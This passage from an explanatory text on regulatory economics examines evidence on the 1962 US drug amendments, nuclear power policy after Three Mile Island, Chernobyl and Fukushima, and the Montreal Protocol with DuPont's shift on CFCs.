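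Finally, Peltzman estimated that the largest effect, the loss of benefits from drugs that never appeared, was worth $300 million to $400 million a year. He measured this by how much more than the price buyers would have been willing to pay. Weaker competition also raised the prices of older drugs, which cost patients another $50 million, while buying fewer useless drugs saved them less than $100 million. He put the net loss at $250 million to $350 million a year, or about 6 percent of all spending on drugs, and concluded that the country should return to its pre-1962 rules.

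### Other explanations for the fall in new drugs

The weakest part of the study is the claim that the amendments caused the entire decline. Peltzman's model included the demand for drugs but nothing about how hard they were to discover or test. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), list several other possible causes. FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt argued that researchers had already made the easier discoveries, and pointed out that new drugs had also become rarer in Britain, France and West Germany. Better methods for detecting side effects had made testing more expensive. Thalidomide itself had frightened doctors and manufacturers. The economist Stanley Lebergott thought that companies would have tested fewer risky drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing".

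The FDA also claimed that the number of important new drugs had hardly changed. This is hard to check because the agency kept changing which drugs it counted as important. Its four lists for 1959 contain between 4 and 21 drugs. Sales figures suggest a real decline, since recently introduced drugs fell from 20 percent of prescription drug sales in 1961 to 5.5 percent in 1971.

Grabowski and his colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effects of the amendments from these other causes. Britain had a similar drug industry and had suffered directly from thalidomide. It began reviewing the safety of new drugs before sale in 1963, but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. If discoveries were simply getting harder, British research should have become less productive at about the same rate as American research.

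British research also became less productive, but more slowly than American research. American companies' research spending per new drug introduced rose from about $4 million in 1960–61 to about $26 million in 1966–70, in 1963 prices. The British figure rose from about $2.5 million to $7 million. Using more detailed calculations, the economists estimated that regulation had multiplied the average cost of a new American drug by between 1.8 and 2.3, accounting for more than a third of the total increase.

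They chose assumptions that tend to make this estimate too low. For example, they blamed none of the British decline on regulation, although British rules had also become stricter. But they had only two years of British figures from before 1962, so the starting point is uncertain.

Peltzman's result depends heavily on how much of the decline in new drugs the amendments caused. If they caused half of it instead of all of it, the missed benefits and the price increases would be roughly half as large. The net loss would then be about $75 million to $125 million a year, assuming patients still saved the full $100 million by avoiding useless drugs. If the amendments caused a third of the decline, the gains and losses would nearly cancel out.

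An earlier dissertation by James Jondrow had found that the benefits of the amendments far outweighed their costs, but it left out the value of the missing drugs. Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins questioned how Peltzman measured the benefits. They pointed out that some doctors prescribe too little of an unproven drug, and that better evidence would help their patients too. Peltzman's method assumed that doctors always erred by prescribing too much. He accepted the point in principle but said that it did not change his main finding.

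### The review of older drugs

The 1962 amendments also applied to drugs already on sale. The FDA had approved more than 3,400 of them since 1938 without checking whether they worked, and it asked the National Academy of Sciences to help judge them. The National Academies' *The Drug Efficacy Study* (2013) describes how 180 specialists in thirty panels reviewed the evidence between 1966 and 1969. They judged each claim for each drug separately, which meant tens of thousands of decisions. Many drugs lacked good evidence for their makers' claims.

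This seems to contradict Peltzman's figure of 10 percent, but he looked at new compounds, while the review also covered products such as combinations of older ingredients. A useless product might also sell very little. Jondrow used the academy's ratings, and Grabowski reports that Jondrow and Peltzman found similar rates of use of ineffective drugs.

The review is still a problem for Peltzman's argument, which relied on doctors to notice when a drug didn't work. If they had done so reliably, the panels would have found fewer unproven drugs. The review also showed how slowly the government removes a product once people are used to it. The FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on one group of hormone tablets in May 2026, sixty years after the review began. A few cases are still open, and those drugs can stay on sale until the FDA decides.

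### Small drug companies and large ones

In October 1962, *Time* predicted that the amendments would make little difference to the best drug companies, whose standards were already high. It expected "second-team" companies to have higher costs and thought some might close.

Later research supports much of this prediction. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, again used British trends to distinguish the effects of FDA rules from other causes, but estimated those effects separately for companies with small and large research budgets. Small companies suffered "devastating" falls in research productivity. The largest had only moderate falls and apparently benefited overall, because the sales they gained from weaker competition more than made up for the loss.

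Trials are a fixed cost, like the testing programme in the earlier example, and a company with many drugs can also survive a few failures. Before the amendments, about one in three drugs that entered human testing reached the market, but by the 1970s fewer than one in ten did.

Grabowski's figures show the same pattern. In 1957–61, 51 American companies introduced at least one new chemical entity, but only 23 did in 1967–71. The four largest companies' share of new drug sales rose from 24 to 49 percent. In Britain the four largest companies' share fell sharply during the 1960s, so more difficult science probably doesn't fully explain the American change.

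The evidence that large companies gained in absolute terms is weaker. The four largest companies' share of American drug sales rose slightly, from 25.4 percent in 1962 to 27.8 percent in 1973. Several studies found that the returns on drug research fell sharply after 1962, and large companies did most of that research. They may have made more money from their old drugs and less from new ones. Their advantage also did not last. Danzon and Keuffel report that thousands of small companies later entered the industry.

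The large companies' clearest gain was keeping 17 years of patent protection, because Congress left out Kefauver's plan to make them share a new drug after three. Senators shelved the plan before thalidomide became a scandal, so public anger did not cause this outcome, but it didn't reverse it either.

### The drug laws under the four-question test

Unsafe drugs were a real hazard, and there is strong evidence that safety review before sale reduced it. The closest thing to an experiment was thalidomide, which injured thousands of children in countries that let companies sell it, and far fewer in the United States, where an official could keep it off the market. One case can't show how many lives such reviews save in an average year, but the harm was so large that the reviews may be justified even if they rarely prevent it.

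The evidence for the additional rules of 1962 is more mixed. They forced companies to produce better information and removed some useless drugs, but it is harder to show that they prevented many injuries. William Wardell compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States. He found that Britain had suffered little extra harm from its more relaxed rules in the 1960s and had benefited from getting effective drugs sooner.

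There is fairly good evidence that large drug companies gained an advantage over small ones, and weaker evidence that they ended up richer than they would have been without the amendments. Neither finding shows that the companies captured the FDA, because testing rules that applied equally to every company could have had both effects.

The main new risk was that patients would have to wait for useful drugs or never get them. The average time for FDA approval rose from seven months in 1962 to 27 months after 1967. Some patients kept taking older drugs while they waited, and Wardell noted that the older drugs did far more damage than the new ones Britain had allowed. Expensive trials also discouraged companies from working on rare diseases, because so few patients would buy the drugs. In 1983 Congress offered tax credits and seven years of protection from competition for drugs that treat rare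 diseases, and many more appeared.

Congress also tried to shorten the wait with a 1992 law. The typical review of a high-priority drug then fell from 14.9 months in 1993 to 6.7 months in 2003. Olson, whose work Danzon and Keuffel summarize, estimated that faster reviews led to between 60 and 84 percent more reports of serious side effects from these drugs. But by her most cautious estimate, those side effects offset only about 8 percent of the years of life patients gained by getting the drugs earlier. That suggests the FDA had been too slow with its most important drugs. It does not support Peltzman's larger conclusion that the country should abandon the 1962 rules, because companies still had to prove that these drugs worked.

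## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

When regulators delay or close a nuclear reactor, power companies usually burn more coal or gas instead, and the pollution harms people who may live nowhere near a reactor. This is an unusually large example of risk substitution, which also occurs when regulators delay a new medicine and some patients stay on an older one.

A nuclear plant makes electricity from the heat of splitting atoms. Its worst hazard is a meltdown, in which the fuel overheats and may release radioactive material. On March 28, 1979, failed equipment and operators' mistakes caused a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. *The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) reports that people nearby received an average dose smaller than two days of natural background radiation, and that the federal regulator found no injuries. The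 accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse. On April 26, 1986, explosions tore open a badly designed reactor, and a fire spread radioactive material across Europe for about nine days. About 30 workers and firefighters died within months. *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* (Scientific American, 2016) gives an estimate of tens of thousands of cancer cases across Europe over 80 years, too few to detect against the normal rate. Thyroid cancer did rise noticeably in parts of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, though only 1 to 2 percent of those cases were fatal.

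### How opposition became rules

In March 1979 President Jimmy Carter still wanted to speed up reactor licensing, but by April he was calling nuclear power a last resort. The commission he appointed to investigate Three Mile Island recommended postponing new licences and abolishing the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal licensing agency. The NRC survived, but according to Poberejsky and Gex, it licensed no new plants for 30 years. Utilities still finished many of the plants they had already started.

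A utility with permission to build a nuclear plant could not be sure that the requirements would stay the same. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, describe how citizens could object after a plant's approval and how regulators often added requirements during construction. Such changes are expensive because they cause delays after the utility has borrowed most of the money. If it owes $5 billion on a half-built plant at 8 percent interest, each year of delay adds $400 million in interest.

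Local politics also affected costs. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) links pro-environmental politics in American states to higher construction costs for nuclear plants but not for coal plants. Many leading environmentalists of the 1970s preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a temporary fuel. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) notes that building times grew in Western countries but stayed short in East Asia, and attributes part of the difference to the powers of local governments.

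Some countries decided to give up nuclear power. In Germany, where protests dated back to the 1970s, a coalition of Social Democrats and Greens took office in 1998, banned new reactors and negotiated the closure of existing ones by about 2022. Angela Merkel's government later extended the lives of the newest reactors into the 2030s. In March 2011, a tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. About 250,000 Germans protested, and within three months the government had returned to the 2022 deadline and permanently closed eight of the country's 17 reactors. The last three closed in April 2023.

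### Did Chernobyl stop nuclear construction?

Makarin and colleagues compared the growth in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in 34 countries. The average country added between 0.3 and 0.7 fewer reactors a year after the accident, depending on how they controlled for economic growth and long-term trends. In the 15 democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985, the drop was between 0.7 and 1.2 a year. In the other 19 countries, it was at most 0.3.

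This comparison has a timing problem. Reactors take years to build, so most of those that opened in the late 1980s dated from decisions in the 1970s. Chernobyl could delay or end projects under way. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian, 2023), an earlier version of the study, attributed the slowdown to construction delays in democracies. But the accident can't explain why a utility had placed no order in 1978.

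American utilities had started to lose interest in nuclear power well before either accident. About 40 percent of all American reactor cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand had slowed sharply. In 1974 the government expected the country to need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but as Scientific American points out, 500 would have produced all the electricity Americans used that year. Construction was also going badly. A public power consortium in Washington State tried to build five reactors to three different designs and ended up with one of the largest municipal bond defaults in American history.

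Three Mile Island probably made this decline much steeper. Utilities had abandoned only three reactors during construction before the accident, but they abandoned 32 between 1980 and 1984. A company loses far more money by abandoning a half-built reactor than by dropping a plan, so these decisions suggest a real change in prospects. High interest rates and a recession in the early 1980s would also have pushed utilities to abandon reactors. Chernobyl was not a factor, since all 32 decisions came before it.

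### Coal and oil interests

Coal and oil producers, nuclear power's established rivals, had opposed it for decades. In the 1960s coal companies, miners' unions and railroads formed a lobby, the National Coal Policy Council, which fought federal support for nuclear power. In 1970 the head of Atlantic Richfield, an oil company, gave $200,000 to Friends of the Earth, an environmental group that strongly opposed nuclear power. In Yandle's terms, the donor was a bootlegger, with a financial interest in restricting nuclear power, and Friends of the Earth was a Baptist, opposing it on principle.

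To see whether Chernobyl gave nuclear power's fossil-fuel rivals more influence, Makarin and colleagues matched those companies' donations to members of Congress with the members' votes on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. They compared each member's votes when he or she had received more of this money with the same member's votes when he or she had received less. Before Chernobyl, members were no less likely to vote for nuclear power when they had received more. After Chernobyl, members who had received more were less likely to vote for it and more likely to vote against it.

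The shift was concentrated in close votes and in 37 bills that directly affected nuclear development and investment. On those bills, fossil-fuel money was associated with more support for nuclear power before the accident, but not afterwards.

Fossil-fuel companies also increased their donations relative to other companies, by about 40 percent in the 1986 election cycle and 49 percent over the following decade. These estimates are only weakly significant, and most of the increase seems to come from more companies giving, with little sign that gifts grew larger. The increase after Fukushima was about 145 percent.

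These results fit the idea that donations bought votes, but they don't prove it. Oil and coal companies also care about taxes, drilling and pollution rules, and they may have moved their money toward members who were already turning against nuclear power.

The evidence from newspapers has a similar weakness. The economists collected the three best-selling daily papers in each state for the six months before and after Chernobyl, and used ChatGPT to classify articles as for or against nuclear power. Papers that had carried more fossil-fuel advertising before the accident published more anti-nuclear articles after it. Those with a 10 percent larger share of such advertising published about 2 percent more of these articles. The companies did not increase their advertising after Chernobyl, so they were not buying extra coverage. Editors may have wanted to please important advertisers, but papers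 with many oil and coal advertisements may also have had many readers who worked in those industries.

In Britain, nuclear power's rivals included workers as well as companies. Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend less on coal miners, who had lost a long strike a year before Chernobyl. Mining unions openly sponsored some Labour members of Parliament. After the accident, these MPs each gave about one and a half more anti-nuclear speeches a year, relative to other MPs. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change, and the mining MPs did not start talking noticeably more about health or clean water, which suggests that they were not motivated by a general concern for safety. Most of the increase came from 1987 onwards, around a general election. It is less clear that the speeches had any effect, because Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power and a central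 board made most decisions.

In *The Unseen Fallout* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), the economist Alex Tabarrok writes that lobbying like this "is just how democracy works." He found the background material on nuclear construction and air pollution more interesting, and that material is also a better basis for judging the policies.

### Older reactors and dirtier air

Utilities that had stopped building new reactors kept old ones running, some past their planned retirement dates. Makarin and colleagues find that after Chernobyl, the average age of reactors in democracies rose by almost four years relative to reactors elsewhere. Using records of nuclear incidents since 1950, they estimate that risk rises with a reactor's age and is higher for early designs. By this estimate, risk in democracies rose by about a quarter of the average level, compared with other countries. The estimate mostly reflects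 incidents much smaller than a meltdown. The first of the much safer third-generation reactors didn't open until 1996, so reactors built in the decade after Chernobyl would have been newer but not fundamentally different.

Their estimate for air pollution has three steps:

- Satellite images from 2001 to 2020 show that haze in the nearest city fell by about a fifth after a nuclear plant opened.
- Standard estimates of the health effects of fine particles turn this into about 816,000 extra years of life per plant.
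- A loss of 0.3 reactors a year in each of 34 countries over 38 years makes 389 missing reactors, and multiplying the two numbers gives 318 million lost years of life.

The economists extended the trend in reactor construction from before Chernobyl and estimated that the United States built 173 fewer reactors than it otherwise would have, which led to the loss of 141 million years of life. For Britain, they estimated 40 fewer reactors and 33 million years of life lost.

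These totals are probably too high. The health benefit is per plant, but the 389 are individual reactors, and many plants have two or more. If the missing reactors had been built two to a plant, the worldwide loss would fall to about 159 million years of life. The totals are also based on Chernobyl causing the entire slowdown. If other causes accounted for half of it, the loss would fall further, to about 80 million years. That would still be far more than the toll of the accident itself, which would be one million years even if the radiation eventually killed 50,000 people and each lost 20 years of life.

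The economists warn against taking the numbers literally. They could not put a value on the meltdowns that the slowdown may have prevented, because meltdowns are so rare and vary so much in severity. So they do not claim to know whether the world was worse off overall. The figures come from a preliminary draft of July 2024, and Makarin writes in *Working Papers and Selected Work in Progress* that a major revision is coming.

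### The German and Japanese closures

Closing a working reactor is easier to study than failing to build one, because researchers know how much electricity was lost and when. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany’s Nuclear Phase-Out*, examined the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data about demand, prices, weather and power plants, then used it to predict each plant's output with and without the closures.

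| Average yearly effect of the German closures, 2011–2017 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Nuclear electricity | down 53 terawatt-hours (38 percent) |
| Electricity from hard coal | up 28.5 terawatt-hours (32 percent) |
| Net imports of electricity | up 10 terawatt-hours (37 percent) |
| Wholesale price of electricity | up 3.9 percent |
| Carbon dioxide emissions from power plants | up 13 percent |
| Deaths from air pollution | up by about 1,100 |

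Jarvis and colleagues put the total cost of Germany's nuclear phase-out at about $12 billion a year, with more than 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The benefit of lower accident risk and less nuclear waste was only $0.2 billion, or $2 billion if nuclear power were ten times as harmful as they assumed. The pollution estimate is uncertain, since the cost of these deaths fell from $8.7 billion to $4.3 billion when they used readings from air monitors near the power plants. The final version of the paper, published in 2022, puts the total at €3 billion to €8 billion. Deschenes (2022) says in *Out of phase* that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after the researchers allowed for faster investment in renewable energy.

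The closures could still make sense if a disaster in Germany was likely enough. Jarvis and colleagues assumed that the policy would bring closures forward by ten years and that an accident like Fukushima would cost $750 billion. On their original figures, the closures would break even only if the chance of such an accident by 2032 was one in three. At the low end of their final range, the chance would have to be about one in ten. They cite an estimate of accident rates that implies a chance of about one in 100 for all of Germany's reactors together.

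Coal companies gained from Germany's nuclear phase-out. Yearly operating profits rose by about 17 percent at plants burning lignite (a soft, dirty coal) and by 64 percent at those burning hard coal, while profits at nuclear plants fell by about a third. But the four companies that owned the reactors also owned many fossil-fuel plants, and they opposed the closures. The policy had 81 percent support in a 2015 survey. Public fear explains the policy better than regulatory capture does, even though an established rival industry profited.

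Japan had stopped all its nuclear production within 14 months of Fukushima. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2020), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, found that expensive imported fuel raised electricity prices by around 10 percent in regions that had used little nuclear power and by up to 40 percent in those that had relied on it. Households then used less electricity, especially in winter. The economists compared deaths in cold weather at different electricity prices and estimated that the price increases killed at least 1,280 people between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities. These cities had 28 percent of the population, so the same rate across the country would mean about 4,600 deaths. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, likewise link the government's energy-saving targets to extra deaths in extreme temperatures.

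Neidell and colleagues compared their estimate with the deaths from the accident, which they put at 1,232 from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had probably done more harm. The summary of the final version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), drops this conclusion. The shutdown should instead be weighed against the future accidents it might have prevented, since shutting other reactors could not save anyone the accident had already harmed. Nobody has measured that benefit well.

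### Rules that made reactors safer

Some rules that followed the accidents dealt directly with what had gone wrong. After Chernobyl, engineers studied every reactor of the same type and corrected its design flaws. GZERO Media (2026) reports that countries also tightened their safety standards and installed faster shutdown systems. Governments agreed to warn each other about accidents, which the Soviet Union had at first failed to do. These measures made reactors that were already running less dangerous without requiring anyone to burn more coal.

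The lesson of Fukushima was equally specific. The Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and faced waves of a similar height, but it had a 14.7-metre sea wall and shut down safely. Fukushima Daiichi had a 5.7-metre wall and kept its backup generators in basements that flooded. Higher walls and waterproof generators would have addressed that failure without closing reactors that faced no such threat, including most of those in Germany.

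Bans, phase-outs and halts to licensing prevent accidents only by reducing the number of reactors. They don't make the old reactors that stay open any safer.

Requirements that regulators add during construction can both reduce real risks and protect incumbents. A stronger cooling system is a real improvement, but it costs far more if builders have already poured the concrete. Regulators could get much of the same safety by settling the standard before construction starts and reopening it only for serious faults.

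Strict rules for operating reactors seem to have done less commercial damage. American reactors produced about 60 percent of their maximum output until 1985, but about 90 percent by 2000, long after the rules had tightened. The American Action Forum, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, estimates that regulation costs an average plant about $60 million a year. For a large reactor running 90 percent of the time, that is less than one cent per kilowatt-hour.

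### Nuclear policy in 2025 and 2026

Forty years after Chernobyl, many governments are again interested in nuclear power. The National (2026) attributes this partly to climate targets and says better designs and stricter rules have improved the technology's reputation. Isachenkov (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, says the Iran war has also contributed to the revival.

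In the United States, political pressure now favours faster approval. In May 2025, President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power, one of which required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. Makarin and colleagues say the process usually takes six to seven years. A few weeks later, Trump fired Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner and former chair, without giving a cause. In *When Power Becomes a Liability*, Lovering worries about the agency's independence. She cites a report that a member of the administration's cost-cutting team said people should assume the NRC would do whatever it was told.

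A deadline could remove some of the delay that made American reactors so expensive, but political control over safety decisions could produce the "corrosive" capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. Weaker rules could also hurt the industry in the long run, since another serious accident would probably bring back public opposition.

Faster licensing may not make new reactors affordable. The cost of two reactors in Georgia rose from $14 billion to $23 billion during construction, and in 2017 utilities in South Carolina abandoned two more of the same design after delays and cost overruns. Urgewald (2026), a campaign group that opposes nuclear power, finds similar delays and rising budgets around the world, and argues that wind and solar power are cheaper and quicker to build. China, however, finished four reactors of the American design used in Georgia before the United States had completed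 its first two, according to HuffPost's *How China Became The World’s New Nuclear Energy Superstar*.

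## Ozone-destroying chemicals and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once seemed close to ideal industrial chemicals because they don't burn, are barely toxic and were cheap to make. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, push sprays out of cans, blow foam and clean circuit boards. In the mid-1970s the American company DuPont, which sold them under the name Freon, had more than half of US production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's.

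CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where a layer of ozone absorbs much of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. There they destroy ozone in a repeating cycle:

1. Ultraviolet light breaks up a CFC molecule and frees a chlorine atom.
2. The chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, which has three, and leaves ordinary oxygen.
3. The chlorine loses that oxygen atom to another loose one and is free to attack more ozone.

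Because the chlorine survives, one atom can destroy many ozone molecules. The damage is worst over Antarctica. According to NOAA (2026), the US ocean and weather agency, a ring of strong winds there traps very cold air in which clouds form, and reactions on the cloud particles make the ozone loss possible.

### From spray cans to a treaty

Two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed this mechanism in 1974. The British scientist James Lovelock had already found that nearly all the CFCs ever released, about a billion pounds, were still in the air. Nobody had yet observed any loss of ozone.

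Consumers turned against aerosol sprays. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced at a news conference in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other big brands followed, which put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York required labels on them. The federal government banned most aerosol uses in 1978, after much of the market had already moved away from CFCs. European governments rejected this approach, and European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays. American producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the global market because of the ban.

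Once the spray cans had gone, the public lost interest. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to limit other uses of CFCs, after the National Academy of Sciences predicted a 16 percent loss of ozone. The academy then cut its prediction to between 2 and 4 percent, and the new Reagan administration had little enthusiasm for more regulation. Meanwhile, refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam used more CFCs every year. By the mid-1980s this growth had more than made up for the fall in aerosols, so the backlash had removed the most visible use of CFCs without stopping the hazard from growing.

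In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Researchers had expected a slow decline, and they disagreed about whether CFCs or natural causes were responsible. In 1986, before the cause was settled, the campaigner David Doniger, of the Natural Resources Defense Council, warned of an emergency that would make Chernobyl "look like a trash fire at the county dump".

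Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It required developed countries to cut their use of the main CFCs to half of 1986 levels by 1999. Almost immediately afterwards, aircraft measurements provided strong evidence that chlorine was causing the Antarctic ozone hole.

The treaty was easy to tighten. DeSombre (2000) explains in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that two-thirds of the member countries could vote for faster cuts to chemicals the treaty already listed. Six months after formal notice, the new deadline bound every member, including those that had voted against it. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

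### DuPont changes sides

In June 1975 DuPont said in a *New York Times* advertisement that it would stop making any CFC that reputable evidence showed to be a health hazard. *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace fact sheet, reports that two weeks later a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman calling the ozone theory "a science fiction tale". DuPont asked Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence and warned that 200,000 jobs depended on CFCs.

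The company also spent about $70 million looking for substitutes in the second half of the 1970s. In 1980 it helped found a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, to resist the EPA's new proposal. Around the same time it stopped its research on substitutes. The substitutes were more expensive than CFCs, and customers had no reason to pay more while they could still buy CFCs.

In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began to calculate what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Almost every scenario led to a significant loss of ozone. That September DuPont came out in favour of an international limit, and restarted its research the same year. But while the EPA favoured a complete phase-out within ten years, DuPont preferred 20 to 30.

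On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. Eleven days later, a panel organized by NASA reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. DuPont's Mack McFarland was the only panel member from industry. On March 24, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. By 1991, its executives were urging the EPA to bring the phaseout deadline forward.

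### Did DuPont support the treaty for profit?

Maxwell and Briscoe argue that international rules offered DuPont a better business than the one it had. After the aerosol ban, American producers had too many factories and could not raise their inflation-adjusted prices, which stayed flat for more than a decade. DuPont expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times the price of CFCs. The two main kinds were HCFCs, which are chemically similar to CFCs but destroy less ozone, and HFCs, which contain no chlorine and do not damage the ozone layer.

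Customers would pay the higher prices of CFC substitutes only if governments took CFCs off the market. At five times the price of CFCs, DuPont could sell 75 percent less and still earn 25 percent more revenue, although the substitutes also cost more to make. Most customers could absorb the increase because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator.

Small producers, especially in developing countries, lacked the research budgets to develop substitutes. DuPont could therefore gain from a rule against its own product, because it expected to lead the market for the replacement as well. Maxwell and Briscoe call its alliance with environmental groups a coalition of "the green and the greedy", which is close to Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists. The head of DuPont's Freon division said that with 70 percent of a $3 billion market about to disappear, there was "a tremendous market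 potential".

DuPont said it had followed the science. One of its executives told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had already made its choice in 1986, when it did consider the financial effects.

Some European producers suspected that DuPont had a substitute ready and wanted a treaty to create demand for it. DeSombre rejects this because all the evidence suggests that research on substitutes really had stopped.

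The timing is a bigger problem for an explanation based mainly on profit. CFCs were already a poor business in 1980, DuPont already knew of possible substitutes, and a worldwide limit would have created much the same market for them. Yet the company organized the opposition. But by 1986 scientists had found the ozone hole, and strict American rules looked likely. EPA officials were saying that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up. Steed and the director of the Alliance believed tough domestic rules were inevitable unless the industry acted first.

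DeSombre adds that American producers did not want to face restrictions that their foreign competitors escaped, as had happened with aerosols. A moderate treaty was better for them than a strict American law. Maxwell and Briscoe accept most of this, since they list the threat of US regulation and the political effect of the ozone hole alongside DuPont's commercial interests. The prospect of profit probably helps explain why DuPont led the industry towards a treaty instead of continuing to resist, but it doesn't explain why the company changed its position when it did.

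Falkner, in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, is more doubtful that the producers came out ahead. He argues that they never found a "win-win solution" and settled for shaping rules they had opposed for more than a decade. CFCs brought in only 2 percent of DuPont's revenue in 1987. This small share makes it less likely that the company's strategy centered on substitutes, but it also means DuPont could give up CFCs at little cost and take credit for doing so.

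Falkner doesn't think science settled the matter either. The 1988 findings were inconclusive, and DuPont could have insisted, as most of its customers did, that the 1987 treaty was enough. Its decision to go further divided the industry and made it easier for governments to agree on a full phase-out.

The customers then limited what the chemical companies could earn. WRI's *Ozone Protection in the United States* reports that many American industries stopped using CFCs faster than expected, at lower cost or with greater environmental benefits. Some did so without buying anything from DuPont. The table draws on Falkner and on Maxwell and Briscoe.

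| Use of CFCs | Main replacement | Result for the chemical companies |
|---|---|---|
| Aerosol sprays | Hydrocarbons, which were cheaper than HCFCs | They lost the market |
| Cleaning circuit boards | Water-based cleaners, or processes that needed no cleaning | DuPont lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business |
| Household refrigerators in Germany | Hydrocarbons, with 90 percent of the market by 1996 | Hoechst, a German chemical company, lost sales of HFCs |
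| Large commercial cooling systems | HCFCs and HFCs | They kept the market |

Greenpeace started the change in German refrigerators by persuading a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten of the new models in 1992. American health and safety regulations effectively kept these refrigerators out of the United States, which helped HFC producers.

Congress also taxed CFCs, which sent the government much of the extra money that producers would have collected as supplies shrank and prices rose. The tax on the most common CFCs began at $1.37 a pound in 1990 and reached $5.35 by 1995. Neither Falkner nor Maxwell and Briscoe quantify DuPont's overall gain or loss.

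### The recovery of the ozone layer

The amount of ozone-destroying chemicals over Antarctica has fallen since about 2000. It is about a third of the way back to its level before the ozone hole appeared, according to *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a statement from the UN's weather agency, the WMO. Scientists estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to 1980 levels by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) describes newer research suggesting that space debris and leaks from factories that use these chemicals as raw materials could delay the recovery by up to ten years.

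The size of the ozone hole in any single year depends heavily on the weather, so it is a poor guide to the ozone layer's recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. WMO (2026) put the greatest ozone loss that year at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA attributes its size to an unusually powerful ring of winds. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research quoted by NOAA, estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-destroying chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

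Newman's comparison understates what the treaty achieved, because the peak would have been higher without it. In the mid-1980s, the industry expected CFC production to keep growing by several percent a year. At 3 percent, production would have more than tripled between 1986 and 2026.

The treaty also created some new problems, because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. But so are CFCs, and *World Ozone Day 2026* (International Ozone Commission, 2026) says the treaty has greatly reduced the warming caused by ozone-depleting chemicals. In 2016 governments agreed to cut HFCs as well, which should avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. *Kigali Amendment* (Ozone Secretariat, 2026) reports that world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

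Smuggling was a more immediate problem. Drivers could pay between $200 and $800 to convert an old car's air conditioner, or find a garage that refilled it with illegal CFCs. In some American ports in the 1990s, CFC smuggling was second in value only to narcotics smuggling. DeSombre expected the black market to shrink as the old cars wore out.

### Methyl bromide and the limits of the CFC example

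Farmers use methyl bromide to kill pests in the soil before they plant crops such as strawberries and tomatoes. It releases bromine, which destroys ozone much as chlorine does. Governments added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992 and later agreed that developed countries would stop using it by 2005, except where users had no workable alternative. American growers pressed hard for these exemptions, and for 2005 the United States got permission to use more than a third as much as it had used in 1991. The Ozone Secretariat lists a technical committee's report on exemption requests from as recently as 2024.

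No single product could replace methyl bromide for every crop and pest, and no company was in DuPont's position of expecting to earn more from a ban. Growers also risked more than refrigerator makers did, since a less effective treatment could ruin part of a harvest. The comparison is imperfect because farmers often have unusual political influence, as the margarine laws showed. The exemptions shrank over time, so the lack of a profitable substitute seems to have slowed the phase-out without preventing it.

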